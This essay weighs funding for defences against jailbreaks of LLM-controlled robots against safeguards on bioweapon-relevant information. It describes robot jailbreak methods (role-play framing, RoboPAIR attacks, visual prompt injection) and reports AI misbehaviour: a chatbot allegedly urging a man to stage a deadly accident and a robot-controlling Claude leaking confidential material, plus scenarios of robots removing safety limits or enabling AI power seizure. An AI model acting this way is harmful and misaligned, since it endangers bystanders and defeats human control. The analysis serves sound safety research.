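# How much safety effort robot jailbreaks deserve compared with safeguards on dangerous information

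## Robot jailbreaks, information hazards and the decision between them

A robot jailbreak is an input that makes a robot controlled by a large language model (LLM) carry out a harmful action it would otherwise refuse. Such a robot gets its plans or actions from an LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, or from a model derived from one. Attackers use similar methods to get text from chatbots, and the text that causes most concern contains knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons.

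Work on robot jailbreaks and work on dangerous information draw on some of the same people and money, so a researcher or dollar that goes to one is usually unavailable to the other. Both problems involve people deliberately using AI systems to cause harm. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI systems that act in the physical world, distinguishes such harm from accidents, such as a humanoid robot putting a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Accidents and robots that act on their own goals matter to the choice only when an argument for funding relies on them, for instance because the same fix would prevent both accidents and attacks.

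### How a language model comes to control a robot

The language model in a robot often acts as a planner. In the setup that *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes, a person gives an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", and cameras and other sensors supply information about the room. The model breaks the goal into a sequence of steps, and a translation module turns each step into something the robot can run, such as a motor command or a call to a built-in function. Motors and grippers carry out the step, the sensors pick up the result, and the model revises the remaining steps if something went wrong.

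The model can also write the robot's program. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) treats Code-as-Policies, a 2023 system, as the founding example of this approach. Researchers gave a language model a list of functions and a plain-language instruction, and the model wrote Python code that combined functions for seeing with functions for moving. A person or a checking program can read such code before it runs.

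That is harder with a robot foundation model, which most researchers call a "vision-language-action model". This is a general-purpose model trained to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Engineers take a model that already handles images and language and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Agentic Robots* that some of these models split movements into tokens, the units in which a language model produces text, and so output motion much as a chatbot outputs words. The simplest designs produce no sentence or line of code between instruction and movement for a filter to inspect.

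Commercial systems mix these designs. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest system on 10 November 2026. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, one of its models analyses instructions and camera video to plan, a second generates the movement commands, and the system runs on cloud servers. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes humanoids using the system at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where they sorted loose parts into trays with a 96% success rate.

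General chatbot models have also begun to control robots directly. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, controlled simulated robot arms with no fine-tuning for the tasks. It succeeded 22.48% of the time across 42 tasks, against 19.34% for the best purpose-built model. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) gives 0.88% for the earlier GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. It also reports that on tasks that need precision, Astra succeeded 4% of the time, against 16.75% for the purpose-built model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a combined system in which a robot foundation model proposed each movement and Astra kept or corrected it; about 86% of the executed steps followed the proposal. A controller that fails three times in four in simulation is no use in a factory, but if general models keep getting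 better at controlling robots, the safeguards on chatbots and robots will increasingly be safeguards on the same model.

### What a jailbreak changes

AI laboratories train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak gets around the refusal. An attack on a chatbot succeeds once the model produces the forbidden text. An attack on a robot also requires the model to produce a valid series of commands that the robot's software accepts and its body can perform, which Huang and colleagues call "policy executability". Familiar chatbot tricks, such as asking the model to play a character without rules, often fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that the robot does not have.

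The attacker's job is harder in that respect, but so is the defender's, because the harm in a command depends on the robot's surroundings. "Move forward" is fine in an empty hall but dangerous with a person in the way, and a filter that checks only the words cannot tell the difference. Perlo and colleagues add that with robot foundation models, an attacker might plant the instruction in the camera's view, where a defence built for language alone would miss it.

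An attacker doesn't need to know much about the system. Huang and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have full access, including the model's weights, from gray-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, and black-box attackers, who can only speak or type to the robot. They consider black-box attacks the most common and practical, though often weaker because they rely on trial and error. Perlo and colleagues report that robot dogs and driving assistants already on sale inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, and the RoboPAIR experiments demonstrated this on real machines.

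Such experiments usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempted jailbreaks that produce the harmful output or action. If many harmful plans would not run on a robot, a rate that counts the plans themselves as successes will overstate how often jailbreaks lead to harmful actions.

### Dangerous information and the safeguards on it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This excludes a chatbot's confident mistakes, which might well hinder a would-be attacker. People in AI safety often use the term for the information itself, mainly knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons.

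Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no such detail, because the general idea may be enough to guide a well-prepared group. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent fact that is already public. Adversaries must search countless avenues for a good one, so anyone who narrows the search helps them. This weakens the common objection that everything chatbot safeguards withhold is already on the internet. But Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. A chatbot refusal that is too specific could have the same effect.

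Information-hazard safeguards stop a model from giving out dangerous information. The laboratory trains the model to refuse requests for it and uses filters to check questions and answers. It also monitors for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations and gives only vetted users access to the riskiest capabilities.

The harm that safeguards can prevent depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the AI system than with the other means available. A chatbot provides almost no uplift by repeating a textbook to someone who owns it, but it might provide a lot by finding the mistake in a failed experiment, even if every fact it uses is public.

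### Two hypothetical attacks

A robot with an arm might carry parcels through an office lobby and take spoken requests. An attacker could jailbreak its model by telling it that it is in a film and that the woman by the lift is a stunt dummy. The robot could then break her jaw with its arm, or in a bad case kill her, before somebody presses the stop button. The attacker could have hit her himself, so the robot adds only modestly to his ability to do harm, though it lets him keep his distance and perhaps deny responsibility.

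Someone who wants to start an epidemic might jailbreak a chatbot for help. The chatbot's answer alone hurts nobody. The person would still have to obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work without being caught and release the result, and most people who tried would probably fail at some step. Each step also gives someone other than the chatbot's developer a chance to stop the attack. But if the attack succeeds and the disease spreads from person to person, nobody can end it with a stop button.

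The harm ceiling is the worst harm that one successful misuse could plausibly cause. In the lobby case the harm is bounded, meaning it is limited to the people and property that a single event, such as the misuse of one robot at one site, can reach. In the epidemic case it is catastrophic, meaning thousands of deaths or more, although individual safety frameworks set their own thresholds.

A fleet compromise, in which one attack or flaw gives control of many robots at once, could increase the maximum harm from robots. Robots that depend on shared cloud servers have a common point of failure, but a jailbreak spoken to one robot does not automatically affect the others. To reach them, the attacker would need another flaw, in the servers or in the way the manufacturer sends out updates.

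Comparing the worst harm that each kind of misuse could cause also ignores how often it happens. The expected harm from a kind of misuse is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm when it does. Robot attacks could be frequent and mostly minor, while an epidemic started with dangerous information might never happen. Comparing worst cases or counting incidents is therefore not enough to decide how to divide the funding.

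### Who makes the choice

Safeguard teams in AI laboratories divide staff time and computing power among the misuses they guard against. They also have to limit how many filters they add, because each one refuses some honest questions and users will tolerate only so many refusals. A team whose company supplies models to robot makers must decide how much effort to put into preventing robot jailbreaks and how much into safeguards on dangerous information. A team at a company with no robotics business may face that decision only when a customer connects the model to a machine.

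Philanthropic funders have money, the easiest resource to move, and can put it into either field or neither. Public research agencies also move money, but usually through calls for proposals that fix the subject well in advance. A robot maker has a narrower choice. It can spend engineering time on checks against jailbreaks or build limits on speed and force into the hardware, but it has little control over the information chatbots provide about pathogens.

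A roboticist who moves into biosecurity gives up much of the expertise that made her useful. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats personal fit as a separate factor and puts the impact of the top performers within a field at often 10 to 100 times the median. For an individual researcher, fit can therefore outweigh a sizeable difference between the fields.

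### The next unit of effort

All of these people are deciding what to add to work that others already do, so the relevant measure is marginal value, the harm prevented by the next unit of money or work. Marginal value can be higher for a less important problem. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), according to *Strategic Cause Selection*, in which the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving explains how it chooses causes. The next research dollar may therefore do more against tuberculosis, even though cancer is the bigger problem.

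The usual way to estimate marginal value across different fields is a three-part test of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a formal version in late 2014, according to EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. In the version that 80,000 Hours uses, the three parts multiply to give the quantity of interest:

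good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. The intermediate units cancel when the brackets are multiplied. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars doubles the funding of a field that has one million but adds only 1% to that of a field that has a hundred million.

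In an invented example, problem A kills 1,000 people a year on average and already receives $100 million a year, while problem B kills 20 and receives $1 million. Doubling the spending on either would prevent a tenth of its deaths. The extra $100 million for A would then save 100 lives, or one per million dollars, while the extra $1 million for B would save two. New money therefore does twice as much good on B, even though A is fifty times larger. But if A actually kills 3,000 people a year, new money there would save three lives per million dollars, making A the better use. Estimates for rare catastrophes can easily be off by a factor of three.

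The test assumes that returns diminish, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* offers the rule of thumb that, of two problems similar in scale, the one with ten times the resources is about ten times harder to make progress on. It makes an exception for issues with fewer than about 100 people working on them, where an extra person can sometimes add more than the last one did. Robot jailbreak research is a young field and might fall under that exception, which would further strengthen the case for early spending. A problem with no resources would score as infinitely neglected, so 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million already goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

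Neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for staying away. A robot maker whose product injures a customer can expect lawsuits and lost sales, so some of the work on robot jailbreaks may happen without outside funding. Tractability is typically the hardest part to score, as 80,000 Hours concedes, because it requires predicting what research will achieve. When it is possible to estimate a specific project's effect directly, that estimate is better than the scores for scale, neglect and tractability.

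The answer also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours points out that a well-chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to rank above a broad one, such as "global health". Someone could make robot jailbreaks look urgent by comparing the most exposed robot on the market with all of biosecurity, or trivial by comparing all robots with the most pressing problem in biosecurity. Spending is also hard to divide between the two areas, because general jailbreak research counts as work on chatbots but may also protect robots that run on the same models.

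## How researchers, laboratories and funders justify their priorities

People who want more work on robot safety usually argue that robots are dangerous or that few researchers study the problem. AI laboratories choose which risks to track largely by how bad the worst outcome would be, which puts dangerous information near the top of their lists. Neither argument shows how much harm another dollar would prevent in each field, so a funder convinced by either still has to work out what it implies for a budget.

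### Could an attacker just search the web?

Robey made the most direct comparison in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, a 2024 essay that accompanied the RoboPAIR results. He argued that jailbreaks had so far done little damage because they mostly affected chatbots, and a targeted web search would turn up most of the text a jailbroken chatbot produced. Because a jailbroken robot could hurt someone directly, he considered it "significantly more important" to assess the safety of language models in applications such as robotics.

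Robey's main example was the Unitree Go2, a robot dog that sold for as little as $3,500 and took spoken commands through OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The Thermonator, a related model that cost less than $10,000, carries a flamethrower with a reach of up to 30 feet. He also pointed to reports that militarised versions of the Go2 were collecting data, carrying cargo and doing surveillance in the war in Ukraine.

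The weak point in this argument is that it covers most harmful answers but not all of them. If 95 of every 100 are a web search away, but the other five help someone past a failed step in growing a pathogen, almost all of the expected harm comes from those five. Robey's examples of harmful text were bomb instructions, drug recipes and plans to defraud charities. A search engine is a fairly good substitute for these, but none of them involved troubleshooting an experiment.

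Robey asks whether a chatbot's attacker could do the same thing without the jailbreak, and that test should also apply to robots. The Thermonator's owner can steer it from a phone app, so he gains little by jailbreaking its language model. A jailbreak is more useful to someone who can talk to a robot but has no authority over it, such as a visitor to the office lobby in the earlier example. Robey could fairly reply that dangerous text needs a capable person to act on it, while a robot acts on commands at once. That makes a given robot jailbreak more likely to cause harm than a given chatbot answer, but it doesn't make the harm larger.

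### What the RoboPAIR researchers conceded

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, the paper behind the essay, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) made more cautious claims about the worst case. Their attacks on a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and the Go2 often had a 100% success rate, but the researchers agreed with the view that the technology "does not pose a truly catastrophic risk yet".

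Their first reason was that all three systems lacked the situational awareness and reasoning to carry out harmful actions without targeted prompting and a specific setting. Their second was that the attacks on the wheeled robot and the Go2 also required physical access, so far fewer people could attempt them.

The researchers made this concession while defending their decision to publish an attack, so they had a reason to stress its limits. They also admitted that the case against publishing was perhaps stronger than for chatbot jailbreaks, because robots with language models already worked in safety-critical settings. They still thought it better to find the weaknesses before robots could do serious damage. Published attacks on chatbots had helped other researchers build defences, and they hoped that publishing their attack would do the same for robots.

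Both reasons could stop applying. Models will get better at reasoning, and a robot that accepts instructions over a network can receive them from anywhere. But one robot dog, however capable, can do only limited harm by itself. To kill thousands of people, an attacker would have to control a great many robots or use one to reach something far more dangerous, such as a pathogen in an automated laboratory. The concession therefore supports putting dangerous information first for now if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. This is consistent with Robey's essay, because preventing a limited harm can still deserve the next dollar if the harm is common and cheap to prevent.

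### How laboratories choose which risks to track

The large AI laboratories publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities of their models could cause extreme harm and what safeguards those abilities would require. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what people could already do), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

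The condition that a harm be net new partly addresses Robey's point about web searches. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Text that an ordinary search would have found in 2021 therefore doesn't count. OpenAI still has to measure this added help correctly, which is much harder than defining it.

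A robot jailbreak meets some of the five conditions easily. Researchers have carried it out on real machines and measured how often it works, and a death cannot be remedied. Whether the harm is net new depends on what else the attacker could have done. The jailbreak clearly fails the severity condition, because an attack that kills one or two people is about a thousand times below OpenAI's threshold.

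The other two companies also set thresholds for help with weapons. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold at models that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, without specifying a death toll. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its threshold at models that give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The framework also covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that undermine human control. None of these three versions has a category for robot misuse.

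A company can work on robot safety even if its framework has no category for it. Perlo and colleagues credit researchers at Google DeepMind with one of the few benchmarks for robots' understanding of physical danger. A framework would also still apply to a robot's model if the model could give dangerous help with weapons.

However, the frameworks are a poor guide to dividing a research budget, because companies wrote them to decide when a model needs strong protection. They leave out how many people already work on a risk, and many small harms can add up even if each stays below every threshold. Still, laboratories can reasonably filter risks by severity first when nobody knows how often an attack will happen. A model developer also can't tell whether someone is standing in front of a customer's robot, but the robot's maker can add sensors that detect this. Leaving bounded harms to robot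 makers makes sense if they will deal with them.

### The argument that too few people work on robots

Perlo and colleagues doubt that existing institutions will do enough. They recommend a significant increase in safety research on AI systems that act in the physical world. They want this research to test whether robots resist jailbreaks and hacking, how robots behave in groups, and whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to reality. They suggest that national AI safety institutes could do some of this research, while regulators of industries such as healthcare and construction direct the rest. They do not say which projects should come first or how to distribute the money.

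Perlo and colleagues' own survey of the law also complicates the case for work on robot jailbreaks. Among the risks they examine, physical and informational harms already have the strongest rules, while economic and social harms have very few. For example, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires safety testing of many robots. These rules may protect people less than they appear to, because Perlo and colleagues doubt that laboratories used to testing materials and locking mechanisms can judge a robot that makes its own plans. Still, their survey supports work on lost jobs or concentrated power more strongly than work on jailbreaks.

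The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* explains why industrial safety standards fit AI robots badly. The standards rely on engineers mapping the path of a robot arm and putting a cage or a laser tripwire around it, but a robot that generates its plan on the spot has no fixed path to map. A cage still protects people from a jailbroken arm as well as from a faulty one, as long as it stays in place. The problem grows as robots move into homes and hospitals, where fences can't separate them from people.

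*What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab, describes a later paper by George Pappas, Robey and Zachary Ravichandran. That paper found that research on aligning AI systems, or getting them to act in line with human values, had also focused almost entirely on chatbots. Robey is also an author of the 2024 essay, the RoboPAIR paper and the study by Perlo and colleagues, so these four works are weaker evidence that robots need more attention than four independent judgements would be.

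The fullest argument comes from outside that group. In the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking launch a US non-profit and defend it on grounds of importance, neglectedness and tractability. They count more than $18.7 billion raised by companies that build robot foundation models or humanoid robots, but say that, to their knowledge, dedicated funding for the safety of those models "rounds to zero".

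That contrast is between safety spending and commercial investment, but a funder needs to compare spending on different safety problems. The investment total also includes $1.23 billion for World Labs, for which robotics is one of several uses. The word "dedicated" excludes general jailbreak research and the public grants that paid for RoboPAIR. The institute also acknowledges decades of research on robot safety, although nearly all of it concerns narrow tasks with simple definitions of safety, such as not hitting a factory worker. Even so, few people appear to study how to keep robot foundation models safe, so an extra researcher could make a noticeable difference.

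The institute makes a weaker case for the importance of robot jailbreaks in particular. Malicious users are one of eight risks on its list, which also includes accidents, emotional dependence, lost privacy, inequality and the concentration of power. A donor could agree that all eight together are important and still rank robot jailbreaks low, so the case again depends on how broadly the problem is defined.

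### Robots as the missing hands

The institute's best argument for the importance of misuse is that software needs people to do physical work. Someone using a jailbroken chatbot would still have to build a weapon themselves, but a sufficiently skilled robot could gather the components, assemble the weapon and carry it to a crowded place with no human help.

To show how much this limit matters, the Physical AI Safety Institute cites a lawsuit over Google's Gemini. The chatbot allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage an accident that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. The institute contends that a robot in his place would not have stood in the way of the plan. It also notes that the alleged behaviour arose in a long conversation with one person, and that it knows of no evidence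 that current models pursue such goals without such a conversation. The case illustrates why it matters that a chatbot needs a person to carry out physical acts, but it provides no evidence about how often anyone would jailbreak a robot.

If robots do become that skilled, one that could do the laboratory work in the epidemic example would remove one of the steps at which most attackers would fail. Preventing robot jailbreaks would then help prevent the same catastrophe that safeguards on dangerous information are meant to prevent, and the worst harm a robot could cause would be far greater than in the lobby example.

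The institute concedes that this is not the case today. Robots handle objects so poorly that it would currently be easier for an advanced AI system to persuade people to act than to use robots. The institute argues for starting now because billions of dollars are going into solving this problem and a research community takes years to build. Its argument also depends on the expectation that skilled robots will arrive before AI systems that work only on computers can do robotics research by themselves. If those systems come first, they might do much of the safety work too, and early spending on robot safety would be worth less.

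### Would existing safety work cover robots anyway?

One argument for putting little effort into robot jailbreaks is that robots increasingly run on the same models as chatbots, so better chatbot safeguards might protect both. The Physical AI Safety Institute responds by citing an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude controlled a robot. Claude photographed confidential material with the robot's camera and gave it to the user, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. This one failure shows that a refusal learned in conversation may not carry over to physical action. Chatbot safeguards could still help on robots, though, and a privacy lapse is weak evidence of how a model would respond to requests to injure someone.

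The institute also expects safeguards to be harder to enforce on robots. A chatbot's developer can filter and monitor requests because they pass through its servers. Robot makers have strong reasons to run models on the robot, since it can't stop and wait each time its connection drops. The owner can then try to hack the model or retrain it until it no longer refuses. Google DeepMind's latest system, however, runs in the cloud.

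Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who launched a research organisation called Convergent Robotics in 2026, say there are risks both in giving robots a permanent connection and in leaving it out. Shutting down a dangerous fleet without one may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, but an intruder may be able to use the connection. It could therefore make a single jailbreak easier to stop and a fleet compromise easier to carry out.

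Another argument for holding back is that robot makers will fix the problem themselves to sell their products. The institute accepts that this is true of obvious failures. Robot foundation models typically succeed at about 80–90% of tasks in controlled tests, and few people would buy a home robot that fails so often. But customers can't easily see a rare failure or a weakness that appears only under attack. The institute argues that chatbot companies also had reputations to protect, yet their products allegedly contributed to psychosis and suicide.

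Alt and colleagues also cite British factories of the 1830s, which bought machines that took off many workers' hands and fingers long before the machines were adequately regulated. On IS-Bench, a current safety test, making a model reason explicitly about safety improved its behaviour but made it considerably less capable. A company racing its competitors might not accept that trade-off.

These examples show that markets can fail to protect people, but not how badly the market for robots will fail. Robot makers today face product liability law that factory owners in the 1830s did not. It is also easier to trace a broken jaw to a robot than a suicide to months of conversation. Outside funders will probably find their best opportunities where these pressures are weakest, such as shared tests that benefit every manufacturer but that none wants to pay for alone.

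Research could also backfire by helping companies build more capable robots. Alt and colleagues accept that methods for testing and understanding robots can speed up development. They propose to choose projects carefully and publish selectively, which they expect will help safety methods advance faster than other technologies. Convergent Robotics is too new to have shown that this approach works.

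### Larger risks that have little to do with jailbreaks

Alt and colleagues also worry less about immediate injuries than about robots that alter their own hardware to remove safety limits, build copies of themselves, or make it possible to stage a coup without the cooperation of thousands of soldiers. They say most existing research deals with unreliable robots or deliberate misuse that leads to a failed task or a hurt person. They also expect people to lose the skills to run farms, ports and factories once machines have done the work for long enough.

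If they are right, robot safety matters much more than the lobby example suggests. That doesn't automatically make work on jailbreaks more important, because a filter that stops a stranger from prompting a robot to hit someone will do little about a general who legitimately commands an army of robots. Among the larger risks they describe, the closest to robot jailbreaks are terrorist use of civilian drones and automated laboratories that make and release hazardous substances on command. The laboratory risk again connects robots with biological and chemical weapons.

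One objection to their programme is that advanced language models will eventually solve robotics, including safety. They reply that robotics has no single solution because different physical tasks require different abilities. They add that companies will deploy robots gradually and that people can influence how they do it. The reply is reasonable, but it supports work on robots in general and gives no reason to prioritise work on jailbreaks.

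Many researchers suspect that having a body helps a system learn certain mental abilities, such as an intuitive grasp of physics. Alt and colleagues say they would see less need for separate safety methods inside robot models if models could learn those abilities from text alone. They would still want ways to specify safe behaviour and to monitor what robots do.

In a 2026 talk, *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI*, Alt set out five scenarios ranging from autonomous violence to AI-assisted bioweapons. He suggested that a lack of empirical evidence was holding back progress on all of them. His view weakens any claim that robots already deserve a large share of safety funding, and supports small studies that could show whether they do. Convergent Robotics proposes roughly this kind of study. It plans to attack real robots under realistic conditions, partly because advanced models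 may recognise a simulation and behave better in it.

These arguments have drawn little public criticism. In the only comment under the institute's launch post, a reader who admits not having read the post congratulates the institute on its grant and calls the area obviously important. The institute thanked three outside researchers for feedback, including Adam Gleave, who works on AI safety, and Claire Tomlin, who works on control theory. So far, most of the published objections to the case for robot safety are ones that its supporters chose to answer.

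### What funders say and pay for

The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving included robotics in "Blind Spots", a 2026 series on AI safety topics that it thinks deserve more exploration. Its main concern, set out in *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, is that robots could end AI systems' dependence on people. A system that tried to seize power today would still need people to maintain its hardware. Robots that could repair machines and run factories would remove that need.

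The note also covers an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots and factories until human labour no longer limits growth. This raises the questions of which countries would benefit and what new weapons they might build. Those questions are reasons to forecast the progress of robotics, but a better defence against jailbreaks would do little to answer them.

The note presents misuse as a set of questions: how worried people should be about terrorists gaining control of robots, how bad cyberattacks or corrupted training data could be for widely used robots, and how far anyone could prevent them. According to a footnote, however, robots far short of an army could cause a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving invites applications for funding to lead work on the area, so a researcher could propose to study robot attacks, but it has not taken the position that such attacks are a priority.

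Studying the threat before building defences is sensible when the size of the threat is unknown. A few months of research on how terrorists might use robots costs much less than a programme to defend every robot model. But defences also take time to develop, and waiting for a clear answer could leave robots unprotected when they become common. A funder can limit that risk by paying for a few inexpensive defence projects in the meantime.

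Public money has supported robot jailbreak research more directly. Robey and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation, which supported them through a graduate fellowship programme and two research institutes that specialise in data science and in using machine learning for optimisation. They also thank an Army Research Laboratory programme on robots and other intelligent systems that work together, and a centre for AI-enabled systems called ASSET. The programmes' names suggest that the agencies were funding broad fields in which the team happened to study jailbreaks, so the acknowledgements are weak evidence that either agency ranked robot jailbreaks above other problems.

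### Whether the two fields compete for money

If the RoboPAIR team had never applied for money from an Army robotics programme, that money probably would not have gone to safeguards on pathogen information. The same is true of a robot maker's security budget. Robot jailbreak research funded by such sources therefore takes almost no money from safeguards on dangerous information, and it only needs to be better than other robotics projects to justify its funding.

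Philanthropic funders of AI safety, by contrast, could put their next grant into either field, so a grant for robot safety has to do more good than the best available grant for work on dangerous information. One such funder is BlueDot Impact, a non-profit known for its AI safety courses, whose seed grant started the Physical AI Safety Institute.

Researchers can be harder to replace than funding. Robey worked on attacks and defences for chatbots before he turned to robots, and his RoboPAIR method is based on an earlier chatbot attack. When someone with those skills moves to robots, they have less time for chatbot safety, although what they learn may still benefit it.

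The institute plans 12-week fellowships for people with backgrounds in robotics or machine learning. It hopes to recruit many who now work on making robots more capable, and argues that many of them do so because they see no route into safety. If it succeeds, most of its fellows would otherwise have built better robots, so recruiting them would take little away from work on information-hazard safeguards. Using experienced mentors to train them could take away more. Of the five example research topics for the first fellows, one is jailbreaks and similar attacks on robot models, and another is the security of robot fleets. A donor who cares only about deliberate misuse would therefore also pay for a good deal of other work.

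## Estimating the harm that information-hazard safeguards prevent

To estimate the harm that safeguards on dangerous information prevent, we need to know how likely a mass-casualty biological attack is without AI, how much AI raises that likelihood, what share of the increase safeguards remove, and what the safeguards cost. Most published numbers concern epidemics, and the people who produced them disagree widely.

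### The chance of an attack without AI

There is little historical data for estimating how much harm these safeguards prevent. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks ever. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet almost no one with relevant training has used it to attack anyone.

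A rare catastrophe can easily be absent from the historical record. An event with a 0.3% chance each year has an 86% chance of not happening in 50 years, and an event with a 1.5% chance each year still has a 47% chance of not happening. Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic would be unsurprising at either rate, so researchers rely on forecasts.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest survey of expert forecasts, a 2025 study. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predicting events), for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%. Some of the experts came from biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably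 attract people who already worry about the problem.

To estimate the risk from individuals and very small groups, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how many people have various levels of scientific training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would get past the authorities and how many would try. He put the chance of an attack growing into an epidemic at about one in five, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths if it did. From these estimates, he calculated a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%, and about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

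These figures measure different things. Righetti leaves out governments, while the Forecasting Research Institute's question covers anyone. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues say the institute's follow-up survey counted laboratory leaks as well as attacks. A chatbot's refusals do little to prevent a leak, so it would be a mistake to treat all of the 0.3% as the chance of an attack. The median in the follow-up was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

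### How much mid-2025 models helped novices

The best evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

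Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the data and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so the models could have hindered people slightly or helped them a good deal. The estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, which suggests that small gains on each task did not multiply into a large one.

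Too few people finished for the trial to settle whether models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so the models may have given some help that people couldn't turn into finished work in eight weeks.

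The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, which filter questions and answers. Participants therefore received the kind of help that safeguards are meant to block, and that help was probably modest for novices in mid-2025.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But the participants had only four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never showed one a picture of their work. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models. The models are also out of date. Most of the trial ran on systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks.

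### Whether laboratory skill is the real barrier

Sceptics argue that the dangerous information is already public and that the hard part is laboratory work, which nobody can learn from text. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research then available on the danger and judged it to be at an early stage and often speculative. The trial seems to support the sceptics. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and those who used the models lost confidence in them over the weeks.

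The strongest reply comes from the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed these transcripts for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. A novice who follows wrong instructions will fail however good their technique is. The paper also reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If bad advice caused many of the failures, the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do.

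Even with better advice, the novices might not have finished the work. Only another trial could show whether novices with a 2026 model would, and no such trial appears to have been published.

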